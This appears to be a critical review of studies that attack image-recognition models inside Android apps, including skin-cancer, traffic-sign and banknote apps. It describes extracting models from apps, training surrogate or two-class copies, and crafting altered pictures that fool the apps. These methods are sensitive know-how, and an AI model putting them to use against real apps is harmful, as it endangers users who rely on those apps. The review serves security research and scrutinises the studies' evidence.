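The baseline is well above the 23% that Huang and colleagues reported because that figure is an average over eleven algorithms, several of which barely worked. Their closest algorithm to MIFGSM was the L∞ version of BIM, the same iterative method without momentum. It averaged 39% with a budget of 0.05, almost the same as 12/255. The two studies therefore got similar results for the base-model attack with a strong algorithm. Part of the difference between 66.60% and 23% comes from the choice of algorithm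 rather than the student.

The agreement may be less independent than it looks, because Cao and colleagues may have taken some of the comparison figures from the first study's table instead of measuring them again. They write that they used the same settings for all three attacks, but they report that the blind attack worked on only five apps. A rate of exactly zero on the other five is hard to believe with large test sets, since even the least successful combination of algorithm and budget in their fruit app experiment fooled the app with 52 of 2,657 pictures. The five apps also include the only four on which the blind attack worked in the first study. The fifth is the flower app, on which they had already run a blind attack in the teaching experiment. If they also reused the first study's figures for the base-model attack, its average would rest on only ten pictures per app.

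### Whether the app's answers beat knowing the base model

Both studies attacked the fruit app with BIM, so their results on it can be compared more closely. Huang and colleagues used the base model with a budget of 0.05 and fooled the app's model with one of ten pictures. Cao and colleagues used a VGG trained on the app's answers and fooled it with 34% of the pictures at a budget of 0.016 and 63% at 0.078. If the base-model attack's true success rate were 34%, it would succeed with at most one of ten pictures about 9% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The fruit model was also the least similar of the ten to its base model, so a surrogate trained on its answers should help most there.

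The 27.63-point gap between the two attacks doesn't show that an app's answers help an attacker more than knowledge of the base model in general. The base-model attacker used MobileNet as the surrogate, and the other attacker used a VGG. On the fruit app, students in the small-network family, which includes MobileNetV2, averaged 22 points less than the VGGs, although all of them learned from the same answers. That difference is almost as large as the gap between the attacks. The student attacker also had a large set of pictures of the right kind, while the base-model attacker had only the public model. A fairer test would use the same network in both attacks, such as a MobileNet trained on the app's answers and one without that training.

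The choice of settings also favoured the student. The researchers picked VGG and MIFGSM because they worked best with taught students on the fruit app, then included that app in the final ten. They describe no similar search for the best base-model attack settings.

An attacker, though, cares more about the size of the gain than its source. He can train a VGG on the app's answers whether or not he knows the base model, and this was the better choice on eight of the ten apps.

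### How black-box the attack was

Cao and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker uses only the model's inputs and answers. The student model does learn only from these, but to collect the answers, the attacker has to unpack the app, find the code that runs the model and add a screen to a copy of the app. An attacker who could only use the app as its users do would have to put about 10,900 pictures through the fruit app's normal screens to train the student.

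Reading an app's code can also reveal details of its model that the attacker is assumed not to know. In the researchers' example, a mushroom-identifying app outside the ten loads a file called "xception103.tflite". Xception is a published image network, so the file name alone suggests the model's structure.

On the victim's phone, the attacker still needs only an altered picture, but he can attack fewer apps this way. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only apps whose developers haven't obfuscated the code, meaning rewritten it to be hard to follow. They write that without the labels, the attack is reduced to a blind one.

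The researchers' main argument for the method is that it gets around protection of the model file. The attacks on these ten apps can't show whether it does, because Huang and colleagues had already extracted all ten models. The method would be most useful against an app whose model is encrypted but whose code is easy to read, but the researchers don't report attacking one.

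## Attacking through a two-class copy trained from the base model

In the two attacks on the ten apps, Huang and colleagues ignored how the developer had retrained the base model, and Cao and colleagues ignored the model's weights, though an attacker can find both in an unpacked app. In 2022, Huang and Chen tried to use both. They started from the app's base model, retrained it the way the developer seemed to have done, and used this copy to work out how to alter the pictures.

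The surrogate copies the app's model only in telling the class that the attacker wants the app to misjudge from one other class. In tests on models that the researchers built themselves, the attack using this surrogate fooled the target model at least twice as often as the base-model attack in 15 of 16 comparisons.

### Building the copy

The attacker first identifies the app's base model, much as in the 2021 study but with a different way of counting matching layers. He then compares the weights to find how many layers to freeze in his own copy. For example, if the developer had retrained the top 60 of MobileNetV2's 154 layers below the classifier, only the first 94, or about 60%, would match the public model. For a quantized model, the attacker would need a public version with the same quantization, because otherwise the rounded weights would look like retrained ones.

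Next he chooses a target class from the app's list of labels, such as "stop sign". He collects pictures of that class and of a second one, runs them through the app's own model and keeps those it classifies correctly. He splits these into a training set and a test set.

The attacker then takes the public base model, freezes the same layers as the developer did and adds a new final layer with two outputs. He trains this model on the first set to produce the two-class copy. He usually has far fewer pictures than the developer had, so the copy may memorise them without learning what the class looks like in general. To reduce this risk, Huang and Chen added altered versions of the pictures, such as rotated and mirrored ones, to the training set.

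The copy is an ordinary trainable model, so the attacker can compute gradients on it. He alters pictures of the target class until the copy assigns them to the second class, then runs them through the app's model. The attack succeeds if the app's model gives any wrong label. The attacker can tell little from the copy about which wrong label that will be, because the app's model may have dozens of other classes.

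### The optimisation goal

Huang and Chen write the construction of the copy as an optimisation problem with two goals and a condition:

maximise s(M_bin, M_fin)

minimise ℓ(f, X_train)

subject to f(X_test) ≥ f′(X_test)

M_bin is the two-class ("binary") copy, and M_fin is the app's fine-tuned model. The function s stands for the two similarity scores, one for structure and one for weights. ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the copy gives the correct label a low probability, and X_train is the training set. In the last line, f is the copy's classifier and f′ is the classifier of the app's model. The copy must be at least as accurate as the app's model on the test set.

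In practice, the attacker solves this in two steps. Ordinary training can't raise s, the number of layers with exactly the same weights in both models, because layers trained separately almost never match exactly. The attacker therefore maximises s before training, by starting from the developer's base model and freezing the same layers the developer froze. Training then optimises only the second line of the problem.

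The test set contains only pictures that the app's model has already classified correctly, so f′ is 100% accurate on it. Taken literally, the condition therefore also requires the copy to classify every test picture correctly. Huang and Chen don't report how accurate their copies were, so it is unclear whether they enforced this.

### Choosing the class that the app confuses with the target

In the default version, the second class is any other class that the app recognises. In the enhanced version, the attacker picks it from the app's own errors. He runs pictures of the target class through the app's model and counts how often it outputs each label. If E is the list of counts and j is the position of the correct label, the second class is

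l_e = the label i ≠ j with the largest count E_i

Huang and Chen give an example from a traffic-sign model and the sign for "no passing". The model labelled 532 pictures correctly. The three wrong labels they list came up 12, 32 and 8 times, and the attacker chooses the one that came up 32 times. Its sign is nearly identical to "no passing" apart from the shape of a red car.

The reasoning is that if the model already mistakes some of the target's pictures for another class, the two classes lie close together in the model, so a smaller change should push a picture across the boundary. Only the model's errors matter here, and they don't always match human judgement. The most frequent wrong label for stop signs was "no passing", although the two signs look quite different. The model most often mistook bougainvillea, a flowering plant, for anthurium, whereas a person would have picked pelargonium.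 Huang and Chen suggest that people compare whole flowers and their colours, while the model may rely more on texture.

Their two descriptions of this class don't quite agree. In one, it is the class whose pictures the model most often mistakes for the target, but the counts measure the reverse, the label that the target's pictures most often receive. The counts are more useful because the attacker wants the model to give the target's pictures a different label.

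The method needs a model that makes mistakes and enough pictures to reveal them. In the example, the four listed counts alone add up to 584 pictures of a single sign. A very accurate model would leave no mistakes to count. The fruit app's model, for instance, classified all 848 test pictures correctly when Zhou and colleagues later tested it.

### Tests on models built for the purpose

To find out when the attack works, Huang and Chen trained their own target models from public ones. They used three base models: MobileNetV2, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2. They also used three collections of pictures:

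- CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures of everyday objects in 10 classes
- GTSRB, with 39,209 training pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes
- Oxford Flowers, with 6,149 training pictures of flowers in 102 classes

They changed one factor at a time and kept the others at their defaults. The defaults were MobileNetV2 with flowers, feature extraction and an algorithm called Clipping-Aware Noise. In each setting they attacked a single target class with 50 correctly classified pictures from the internet, so each picture changes the success rates below by 0.02.

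| What varied | Setting | Base-model attack | Two-class copy | Enhanced copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | MobileNetV2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| | InceptionV3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Pictures | everyday objects (airplane) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| | traffic signs (stop) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| | flowers (bougainvillea) | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Algorithm | fast gradient sign method | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
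| | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| | Clipping-Aware Noise | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The copy was a better surrogate than the base model in every row, and the enhanced copy was better still. But success varied widely between target models. The enhanced copy fooled the traffic-sign model with 39 of 50 pictures and the ResNet50V2 flower model with only ten.

Huang and Chen attribute the difference between base models to accuracy. The MobileNetV2 flower model was the most accurate of the three, at 86.08%, and they suggest that more accurate models are more sensitive to small changes. Their other figures don't support this. The ResNet50V2 model was 82.45% accurate and the InceptionV3 model only 73.73%, yet attacks through the enhanced copy fooled them about equally often. The object and traffic-sign models were almost equally accurate, at 81.79% and 82.70%, but the attacks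 fooled one with 24% of the pictures and the other with 78%.

For traffic signs, their explanation is instead that the classes resemble one another and so lie close together in the model. This is plausible, and it would also explain why the base-model attack did best there. However, they tested only one class per collection, so the difference may come from the choice of stop signs and airplanes as much as from the collections as a whole.

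They also draw opposite conclusions from the results for the three base models. They first write that the attack's effectiveness doesn't depend on the base model, but later advise developers to train several models from different base models and combine their predictions by voting, because the attack's performance changes with the base model. The second conclusion fits the table better. On InceptionV3, the default copy's rate was three times that of the base-model attack, but the counts were six pictures and two.

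### The same setting four times

The default setting appears in four of the paper's tables because each factor's experiment includes it. Comparing its results across those tables gives a rough measure of how much results vary from run to run.

| Experiment | Base-model attack | Two-class copy | Enhanced copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Pictures | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
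| Retrained layers (none) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Algorithms | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The base-model attack ranged from 0.14 to 0.22, a difference of four pictures, and the enhanced copy ranged from 0.44 to 0.48. The gap between them never fell below 0.26, so run-to-run variation can't explain it. The gap between the default and enhanced copies was smaller, between 0.08 and 0.12.

These repeats probably understate the uncertainty. If the researchers had collected 50 new pictures each time, the enhanced copy's rate would typically have moved by about 0.07 in either direction by chance, and four runs would rarely have stayed within 0.04 of one another. They probably reused the same pictures, so the repeats show only how much the results vary when the attack is run again. With 50 pictures, the 95% interval for the true rate is 7% to 26% for a result of 0.14, 24% to 50% for 0.36, and 31% to 58%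 for 0.44.

A single result can't show whether the enhanced copy is better than the default one. Its consistent lead is better evidence: it was ahead in all 16 columns of the paper's four results tables, by three to six pictures each time. But the 16 results involve only three collections of pictures, and 14 of the results come from the flower models. Picking the most confused class seems to help with bougainvillea but may help less for other classes.

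### An algorithm that may not have used the surrogate

Fourteen of the 16 results depend on Clipping-Aware Noise, and it is not clear what this algorithm did. Huang and Chen describe it as a white-box attack, but the paper they cite for it, Rauber and Bethge's *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020), solves a different problem. When noise is added to a picture, any pixel values below black or above white have to be cut off, which makes the noise smaller than intended. Rauber and Bethge found a fast way to calculate how much to enlarge the noise beforehand so that it ends up exactly the intended size.

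One use they give for this is testing a network with random noise, which they call a naive adversarial attack. The noise doesn't depend on the picture or on any gradient. If Huang and Chen altered their pictures this way, the surrogate would not have affected the noise, and all three attacks should have been about equally successful. Instead, the attack using the enhanced copy was about three times as successful as the one using the base model.

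One possible explanation is that they used repeated draws. Foolbox, the library that supplied their attack code, includes a version of the algorithm that draws the noise 100 times by default. If the attack keeps a draw that fools the surrogate, the surrogate determines which random pattern is used. A pattern that fools a close copy of the app's model is then more likely to fool the app's model than one that fools plain MobileNetV2. The researchers may instead have trained the noise to be as harmful as possible, which Rauber and Bethge mention as a second use of their method. That would require the surrogate's gradients.

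The other two algorithms don't raise this doubt, because both compute their changes from the surrogate's gradients. With the fast gradient sign method, the base-model attack fooled the model with 16% of the pictures, the default copy with 34% and the enhanced copy with 40%. These rates are close to those for Clipping-Aware Noise. So the copy's advantage doesn't depend on the doubtful algorithm, but the evidence from the other two algorithms comes from one flower model, with 50 pictures per result.

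The budgets also differed widely. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a picture has 150,528 of them, the fast gradient sign method's limit of 0.025 per value allows a total distance of about 9.7. Clipping-Aware Noise was allowed a total distance of 20, about twice as much, or an average change of about 13 of the 255 brightness steps per value. Carlini and Wagner's attack was allowed only 0.2, about a fiftieth of the fast gradient sign method's distance, so it is unsurprising that it was the least successful. However, Huang and Chen saw a slight blur around the flowers in its pictures, which is hard to explain with so small a change, so the 0.2 limit may not have applied to the pictures they finally tested.

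They tried none of the many-step algorithms that limit the change to each pixel value, which were among the most effective in the 2021 study. The base-model attack was also weaker here than on some real apps. With a slightly smaller budget, the fast gradient sign method had fooled the Pokémon app with seven of ten pictures and the skin-cancer app with eight, although the apps probably misclassified some of those pictures even before the attack.

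### Why the copy helps even when the developer froze everything

When an app's model is trained by feature extraction, the base model and the two-class copy both match it in every layer but the last, so the copy's advantage over the base model must come entirely from its final layer.

For a given picture, let h be the list of features that the frozen layers produce. The app prefers the target class t to another class k as long as

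(w_t − w_k) · h > 0

where w_t and w_k are the weights that the app's final layer gives to the features for each class. The attacker has to change h in a direction that makes this sum negative. The base model's own final layer separates ImageNet's classes, so it may give a direction that has little to do with bougainvillea and anthurium. The copy's final layer learns the difference between those two classes directly.

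Suppose the app uses only two features, colour at 0.5 and texture at 0.6, and outputs the target class when 2 × colour − texture is positive. The sum is 0.4, so the app outputs the target class. The attacker can move each feature by up to 0.2. If the base model's final layer supports its own label by texture − colour, an attack on that label lowers texture and raises colour. The app's sum rises to 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0, which makes its answer harder to change. If a two-class copy has learned colour − texture, an attack on the copy lowers colour and raises texture. The app's sum falls to 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and its answer changes. The second attack works here because the copy's weights have the same signs as the app's, even though the weights are not identical.

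The copy needs to get only one boundary right, since any wrong label counts as a success. Huang and Chen didn't test a copy with all of the app's classes, so their results don't show whether two classes work better than many or are just easier to train.

### When the developer retrained more layers

Huang and Chen also attacked models in which they had retrained the classifier and the top 10 to 60 layers of MobileNetV2 on the flowers.

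| Retrained layers below the classifier | Base-model attack | Two-class copy | Enhanced copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The copy's advantage didn't shrink with 10 to 60 retrained layers. The default copy averaged 0.53 and the enhanced copy 0.61, both higher than in any of the four runs without retrained layers. The base-model attack averaged 0.15, about the same as before.

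Huang and Chen explain that the attack transfers because the copy and the app's model are highly similar in the features that matter for the target class. The attacker repeats the developer's procedure by starting from the same weights, freezing the same layers and training the rest on the same kind of picture. The attacker's retrained layers won't have the same weights as the developer's, but both sets started from the same point and were trained to recognise the same flower. An alteration that works against one model therefore has a fair chance of working against the other.

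This explains why the copy should keep its advantage, but not why it did better than before. Retraining may concentrate the model's information about a flower in features that the copy also learns, though Huang and Chen don't test this. That seems more likely than retraining making a model more fragile in general, because the base-model attack should then have improved too, and it didn't.

The flat results for the base-model attack also conflict with the 2021 study, which found that success rose steeply with similarity to the base model. Here the success rate barely moved as the unchanged share of the model fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. The 2021 study compared apps with different tasks, and that difference may have caused part of the pattern. Alternatively, random noise of this size may fool the flower model at a rate of roughly 0.15, in which case losing similarity could not push the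 success rate much lower.

The experiment covers a moderate amount of retraining. Even when the developer retrains 60 layers, the first 94 stay unchanged, and the attacker's copy shares all of them. The table doesn't show how the copy performs when the developer retrains the whole base model. Huang and Chen also tried combinations of base models, pictures, amounts of retraining and algorithms. They report that the attack remained effective, but published those figures only alongside their code.

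### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs a model that he can extract and run, a public base model that matches it, a list of the app's labels, and example pictures of at least two classes. He does not need access to the developer's training pictures.

The labels are often in a file inside the app's package. An attacker can use them to learn which classes he can target and what to search for, and he may also find the public collection that the developer used. Huang and Chen list a missing label file as one reason their attack failed on some real apps, and they advise developers to encrypt the file. Encryption would slow an attacker down more than stop him, because an app that identifies plants or road signs has to show its labels to users.

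Example pictures are harder to replace. Pictures of flowers and traffic signs are easy to find, but for a rare task such as recognising prostate cancer, Huang and Chen couldn't collect enough to train a useful copy. The enhanced version needs even more, because the attacker has to run enough pictures of the target class through the app's model to find its most common mistakes.

Cao and colleagues' student model needs pictures of everything the app recognises, but the attacker can then use it against any class. A two-class copy needs fewer pictures but works for only one target class. An attacker interested in all 43 traffic signs would have to train 43 copies or settle for the few signs that matter most to them. Huang and Chen compared their copies only with the base-model attack, so it is still unclear which of the two trained surrogates would fool the same model on more pictures.

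## Skin-cancer, traffic-sign and banknote apps among 53 tested

After testing the two-class copy on models of their own, Huang and Chen tried it on apps from Google Play. They found 53 apps with a model fine-tuned from a public one, and report that they successfully attacked 38 of them (71.7%). They give success rates for only three apps. The altered pictures fooled the model 94% of the time in an app that checks skin for cancer, 76% in one that reads traffic signs and 56% in one that identifies banknotes.

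### From 63,112 apps to 53

Huang and Chen downloaded 63,112 apps from categories such as medicine, vehicles and finance. Their software found 1,345 TFLite models in 394 of the apps. Of these models, 1,120 were Google's ready-made Mobile Vision models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. The researchers set aside the 280 apps that contained only Mobile Vision models, which left 114 apps with 225 other models. Of these apps, 53 contained a total of 56 fine-tuned models.

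The 38 attacked apps are 72% of the apps with a fine-tuned model, but only a third of the 114 apps, about 10% of the apps with any TFLite model and 0.06% of all the apps downloaded.

As in 2021, a model counted as fine-tuned if its structure was at least 80% similar to that of a public model. However, the 2022 formula was different:

structural similarity = (L_total − LD) / L_total

L_total is the total number of layers in the two models. LD is the Levenshtein distance, the number of layer additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one model into the other. Suppose two 30-layer models differ in 12 layers. With 12 replacements, the score is (60 − 12) / 60 = 0.8, just high enough to pass. The 2021 formula gives the same pair only 2 × 18 / 60 = 0.6. Some software counts each replacement as two edits, a removal and an addition, which makes the formulas agree. If Huang and Chen counted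 it as one edit, their test was looser, and some of the 56 models may have less in common with a public model than those in the first study.

The table shows what the models do, with the 2021 counts for comparison.

| Task | Base model | Apps, 2022 | Models, 2022 | Models, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | MobileNetV1 and V2 | 23 | 24 | 21 |
| | InceptionV3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | SqueezeNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
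| Object detection | COCO SSD MobileNet v1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| | Google Mobile Object Localizer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image segmentation | DeepLabv3 | 15 | 17 | 7 |
| Pose estimation | PoseNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 53 | 56 | 43 |

Five of the seven rows have the same number of models in both years, although the later search found five times as many TFLite models overall. The two studies probably include many of the same apps. If so, the 53 apps mostly repeat the earlier sample and provide little evidence about whether the problem was spreading.

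### What counted as an attacked app

Huang and Chen counted an attack as successful if the altered pictures of the chosen class could fool the app without people noticing the change. They don't say how many pictures they tried on each app or how many had to work. The 2021 study counted an app as attacked after a single misjudged picture, and Huang and Chen may have done the same. They also don't name the attack algorithm, give the perturbation budget, or say who judged whether the changes were visible. The attack fooled each of the three apps with published rates on more than half of the pictures, so those three would pass any reasonable threshold, but there is no way to tell whether the other 35 would.

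Only 26 of the 53 apps use their fine-tuned models for image recognition, so at least 12 of the 38 successful attacks must have been on apps that detect objects, divide a picture into regions or estimate a person's pose. The two-class copy works by pushing a picture from one class to another. It is not obvious how this would work on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel, or a pose model, which outputs the positions of a person's joints. The researchers don't explain how they adapted the method or what counted as a wrong answer for these models.

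The paper says the reasons for the 15 failures "include" a missing label file and too few pictures for a rare task, so there may have been others. It doesn't say how many apps each reason applies to.

Both reasons reflect what the attacker lacked and are not evidence that the models resisted altered pictures. An attacker who worked out the labels by using the app, or who had medical images, might have succeeded with some of these apps too, so the 71.7% could underestimate the share of models an attacker could fool. It could also be an overestimate if some of the 38 successes rest on one or two pictures.

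### The three apps

All three models came from MobileNetV1, but their developers had retrained very different amounts of it.

| App | Layers retrained | Class attacked | Second class in the copy | Pictures that fooled the app | Wrong answer in the published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | all | melanoma | nevus | 47 of 50 (94%) | "Not recognized", healthy skin |
| Traffic signs | new classifier only | stop | do not overtake | 38 of 50 (76%) | speed limit |
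| Banknotes | top 28 and new classifier | 500 rupees | 100 rupees | 28 of 50 (56%) | 2,000 rupees |

With 50 pictures per app, the 95% interval for the true rate is 84% to 98% for the skin-cancer app, 63% to 86% for the traffic-sign app and 42% to 69% for the banknote app.

The skin-cancer app takes a photograph of the user's skin and either recommends a visit to a dermatologist or gives no advice. Huang and Chen tested their attack on pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, which they found through Google's dataset search engine. The app's model most often mistook melanoma for nevus, an ordinary mole, so they trained the copy to tell those two apart. In their example, the app correctly identified melanoma in the original picture and advised the user to see a dermatologist, but it displayed "You have healthy skin" for the altered picture.

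In the example screen, the model's highest score for the altered picture, 0.66, was for "Not recognized", although Huang and Chen write that the model recognised it as healthy skin with high confidence. Melanoma was second at 0.19, followed by nevus at 0.08 and seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, at 0.06. The attack stopped the model from recognising the picture, and the app reported this to the user as good news. If the app had asked for another photograph whenever the model didn't recognise one, the same altered picture would have done much less harm. That change would also protect users whose photographs are blurred or badly lit.

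The traffic-sign app analyses video from the phone's camera and gives the driver instructions when it recognises an important sign. The developer had trained only a new classifier, so the copy shared every other layer with the app's model. The researchers attacked the stop sign, and the app reported an altered one as a speed limit. The attack succeeded 76% of the time, close to the 78% that the same method reached for stop signs on the researchers' own MobileNetV2 model. Both models most often confused the stop sign with the no-overtaking sign, so the developer may have trained on the same public collection of German signs, or a similar one.

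The banknote app helps people with impaired sight by reading out the value of a note they photograph. The researchers attacked the 500-rupee note, which the model most often mistook for 100 rupees. In the published example, the app read it as 2,000 rupees.

In all three examples, the app's wrong answer differed from the class that the copy had been trained to push towards. The copy for the skin-cancer app pushed towards nevus, but the app returned "Not recognized". The traffic-sign copy pushed towards "do not overtake", but the app returned a speed limit. The banknote copy pushed towards 100 rupees, but the app returned 2,000. Three hand-picked screenshots can't show how often this happened, but they suggest that the alterations worked at least as much by removing what the model uses to recognise the target class as by moving the picture across the nearest boundary. They also show that an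 attacker who needs a particular wrong answer can't rely on this method.

### Retraining and success

The skin-cancer app is the most surprising of the three. Its developer had retrained the whole base model, whereas the researchers never retrained more than the top 60 layers in their laboratory tests. In the 2021 study, apps closer to their base model were easier to fool, so this app should have been the hardest to attack. Instead, attacks on it succeeded most often. The app with only a new classifier came second and the partly retrained one came last, so the success rates didn't follow the amount of retraining.

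The three apps also have different tasks, so comparing them can't separate the effect of retraining from that of the task. The skin-cancer model in the example chooses among only four answers, and two of them, melanoma and nevus, can look alike even to people. Almost any alteration to an image may have been enough to change the model's answer. Huang and Chen report no test of the app with random noise, which would have shown whether this was so.

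If every layer in the app differs from the public model, the developer may have started from the public weights and retrained them all, or copied only the structure and trained it from scratch. Quantization alone could also make every layer differ. The researchers believed the developer had retrained the public weights, and they may be right, but this app's similarity scores can't confirm it.

### The stated gains over the earlier attack

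Huang and Chen also state how much better their attack did than the 2021 base-model attack on each of the three apps. They don't give the earlier attack's success rates, but readers can work them out from the gains.

- For skin cancer, the gain is 56.67%. If the new rate of 94% is 56.67% higher, the old one was 0.94 / 1.5667 = 60%, or 30 of 50 pictures.
- For banknotes, the gain is 143.48%. The old rate would be 0.56 / 2.4348 = 23%, or 11.5 of 50 pictures.
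- For stop signs, the new attack is "2.3 times better". If this means an increase of 230%, the old rate would be 0.76 / 3.3 = 23%. If it means 2.3 times the old rate, that would be 33%, or 16.5 pictures.

The banknote baseline doesn't correspond to a whole number of pictures out of 50, so it can't come from a test on the same 50 pictures. The stop-sign figure doesn't fit such a test either, because no whole number of pictures gives the reported gain. On the first reading, 11 pictures would give a gain of 2.5 and 12 would give 2.2. On the second, 16 pictures would give 2.4 and 17 would give 2.2.

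But 23% is exactly the average that Huang and colleagues reported in 2021 over ten apps and eleven algorithms. Most likely, Huang and Chen compared their banknote result, and probably the stop-sign result, with this published average and did not run the earlier attack on the two apps. They may instead have run it on a different number of pictures and got the same figure by chance, but the paper doesn't mention such a test.

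If they used the old average, these two gains don't measure how much the two-class copy helps. The average comes from other apps, none of which identifies banknotes, and includes several algorithms that barely worked. One of the strongest algorithms in the 2021 study, the L∞ version of BIM, fooled the apps with 39% of the pictures. Compared with that 39%, the gain for banknotes would be 44% instead of 143%.

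The 60% baseline for skin cancer could be a real measurement, but it is oddly high. In the laboratory, the base-model attack never fooled a model with more than 34% of the pictures, even though those models shared most of their weights with the base model and the skin-cancer model shared none. The 2021 study also had a skin-cancer app, with an average success rate of 57%, but its model was a MobileNetV2 in which only the classification layer was new. If the earlier attack did fool the 2022 app with 60% of the pictures, the app was easy to fool even without a copy, and the copy accounts for only part of the 94%.

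None of this affects the new attack's success rates on the three apps, but it means the best evidence for the copy's advantage is still the laboratory comparison, in which the researchers ran both attacks on the same models.

### Two apps that use PyTorch

To see whether the method depends on Google's software, Huang and Chen also tried it on two apps outside the 53, picked at random from those that use PyTorch Mobile, the phone version of a training system that Facebook developed. To adapt their software, they changed the file names it looks for, the public collection it searches for base models and the commands it uses to run a model.

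One app helps visually impaired people recognise obstacles in an uploaded picture. Its developer had added a new classifier to a frozen MobileNetV2. The other uses InceptionV3 to identify crop diseases for farmers. Its developer had retrained the model's top 20 layers and trained a new classifier. For each app, the researchers show one picture that it classified correctly and an altered version that it misclassified.

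Huang and Chen don't report success rates or how many pictures they tried, so the two examples show only that the method can work on models in another format. The crop-disease app would have been the more interesting of the two to measure, because the laboratory attack on an InceptionV3 model succeeded with only 22% of the pictures, even with the enhanced copy. They also suggest that the method would work on text and speech models, but didn't test any.

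### From altered pictures to harm

In the three detailed cases, the researchers showed that altered pictures can make the model misidentify them, so that the app gives the user the wrong answer. From this they infer that attacks on skin-cancer apps could affect doctors' judgement or threaten users' lives, that attacks on traffic-sign models could cause fatal accidents if cars come to rely on such apps, and that attacks on banknote apps could threaten people with impaired sight.

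To cause any of these harms, an attacker must get the victim's app to process an altered picture. The researchers altered digital files and don't describe photographing the results with a phone, though all three apps normally get their pictures from the camera. Later researchers tested attacks through a camera on other apps.

How serious this gap is depends on the app:

- **Skin cancer.** An attacker with enough control over the phone to change the user's photograph could more easily change the app's answer directly. The more ordinary risk is that the app is wrong without any attack. When Zhou and colleagues tested a skin-cancer model from an app or a public collection, it misjudged about one in five unaltered pictures.
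- **Traffic signs.** The attacker would have to alter the sign itself, in a way that survives changing distance and light. The app only advises a driver, who can also see the sign. The fatal accidents that the researchers describe assume a car that acts on the model's answer.
- **Banknotes.** Here an attacker has a clear motive, because someone paying a blind shopkeeper would gain if the app read a 500-rupee note as 2,000. He would have to alter the note itself, though, and the method doesn't let him choose the wrong value. An altered note that the app read as 100 rupees would cost him money.

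In a 2026 survey, lead researcher Huang and colleagues take a more cautious view than before. They repeat the result of 38 out of 53 apps, but list delivering altered pictures as an open problem and call it "impracticable and detectable" once an app is on users' phones.

### Later tests and the developers' response

In the closest later test, part of a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues retrained a similar public model on pictures they had collected and used it as a surrogate to attack nine models, including one that recognises skin cancer. At the highest limit they tried on how much a picture could be altered, the altered pictures fooled the skin-cancer model only about 3% of the time, compared with 94% in the 2022 field test. Pictures computed on the model's own weights fooled it every time at the same limit.

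This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two tests differ in nearly every respect. The later test used a surrogate that was not a two-class copy aimed at melanoma, and its target was probably another model. It also limited the change to a total distance of 1, whereas the main laboratory tests in 2022 allowed 20. The comparison does show how much a surrogate attack depends on the size of the change, but Huang and Chen don't report that size for the field test.

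A direct replication would need the same app versions, but Huang and Chen describe the apps in the paper by what they do and don't name them. They also don't mention contacting the developers, either to warn them before publication or to ask whether they had changed their models afterwards.

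## A test of 245 models taken from 62,583 apps

Huang and Chen attacked only apps whose model came from a public one. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, tried to attack every on-device model they could find, whatever its origin. They built a tool called AdvDroid, which finds the model in an app, works out how the app uses it and runs up to nine attack algorithms against it. Under a much stricter rule for success than those in the earlier studies, the algorithms defeated 16 of 245 models (6.53%) without any preparation and 116 (47.35%) after the tool adapted the attack to each app.

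The 245 models include some that the attacks were not designed for. This weakens the evidence for the researchers' conclusion that models in real apps are harder to attack than those in academic tests.

### From 62,583 apps to 245 models

The researchers collected the apps between May 2020 and October 2021, 22,632 of them from Google Play and 39,951 from other app stores. AdvDroid searched each app for file names, file formats and code typical of 17 frameworks, such as TFLite, that run models on a phone. The search flagged 5,573 apps, of which 568 contained a model. Two weeks of manual checking removed 31 files that weren't models, leaving 960 models. Many were identical copies, so only 245 were distinct.

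| Kind of model | Copies | Distinct models |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected file, public framework | 552 | 177 |
| Protected file, public framework | 170 | 60 |
| Closed framework | 238 | 8 |
| Total | 960 | 245 |

A closed framework is a company's own software, whose file format outsiders don't know. Five models from three such companies, SenseTime, Megvii and Sensory, account for 235 of the 238 copies in the last group. The results below count each distinct model once, however many apps contain it, so they don't show what share of the apps an attacker could fool.

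Many of the 245 models used published designs. The researchers counted 84 MobileNets, 18 SqueezeNets and 13 EfficientNets, almost half of the set, but didn't check how many still had the public weights.

### Working out what goes in and what comes out

Someone who has only a model's file doesn't know how the app prepares a photograph for the model or what each output means. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* also notes that the model doesn't contain its labels and that running it isn't enough to recover them. AdvDroid's main idea is to get this information from the app's own code.

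An attacker has to prepare the picture the same way the app does. In one app, the code subtracts 127.5 from each brightness value (0 to 255) and divides the result by 128.5, so a brightness of 200 becomes 0.56. If the attacker skipped this step, the model would receive a number more than 300 times too large, and its answer would be meaningless. The attacker also has to convert the perturbation budget, since a change of 16 brightness steps becomes a change of about 0.125 in the model's input.

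AdvDroid starts from the line of code where the app runs its model. From there it traces three things:

- It follows the model backwards through the code to the file it came from, because an app may contain several models.
- It follows the input backwards until it reaches a known Android function. A function that creates a bitmap means that the model takes pictures, and one that records sound means that it takes audio. The model's first layer gives the picture size, and nearby code often gives the numbers for rescaling brightness.
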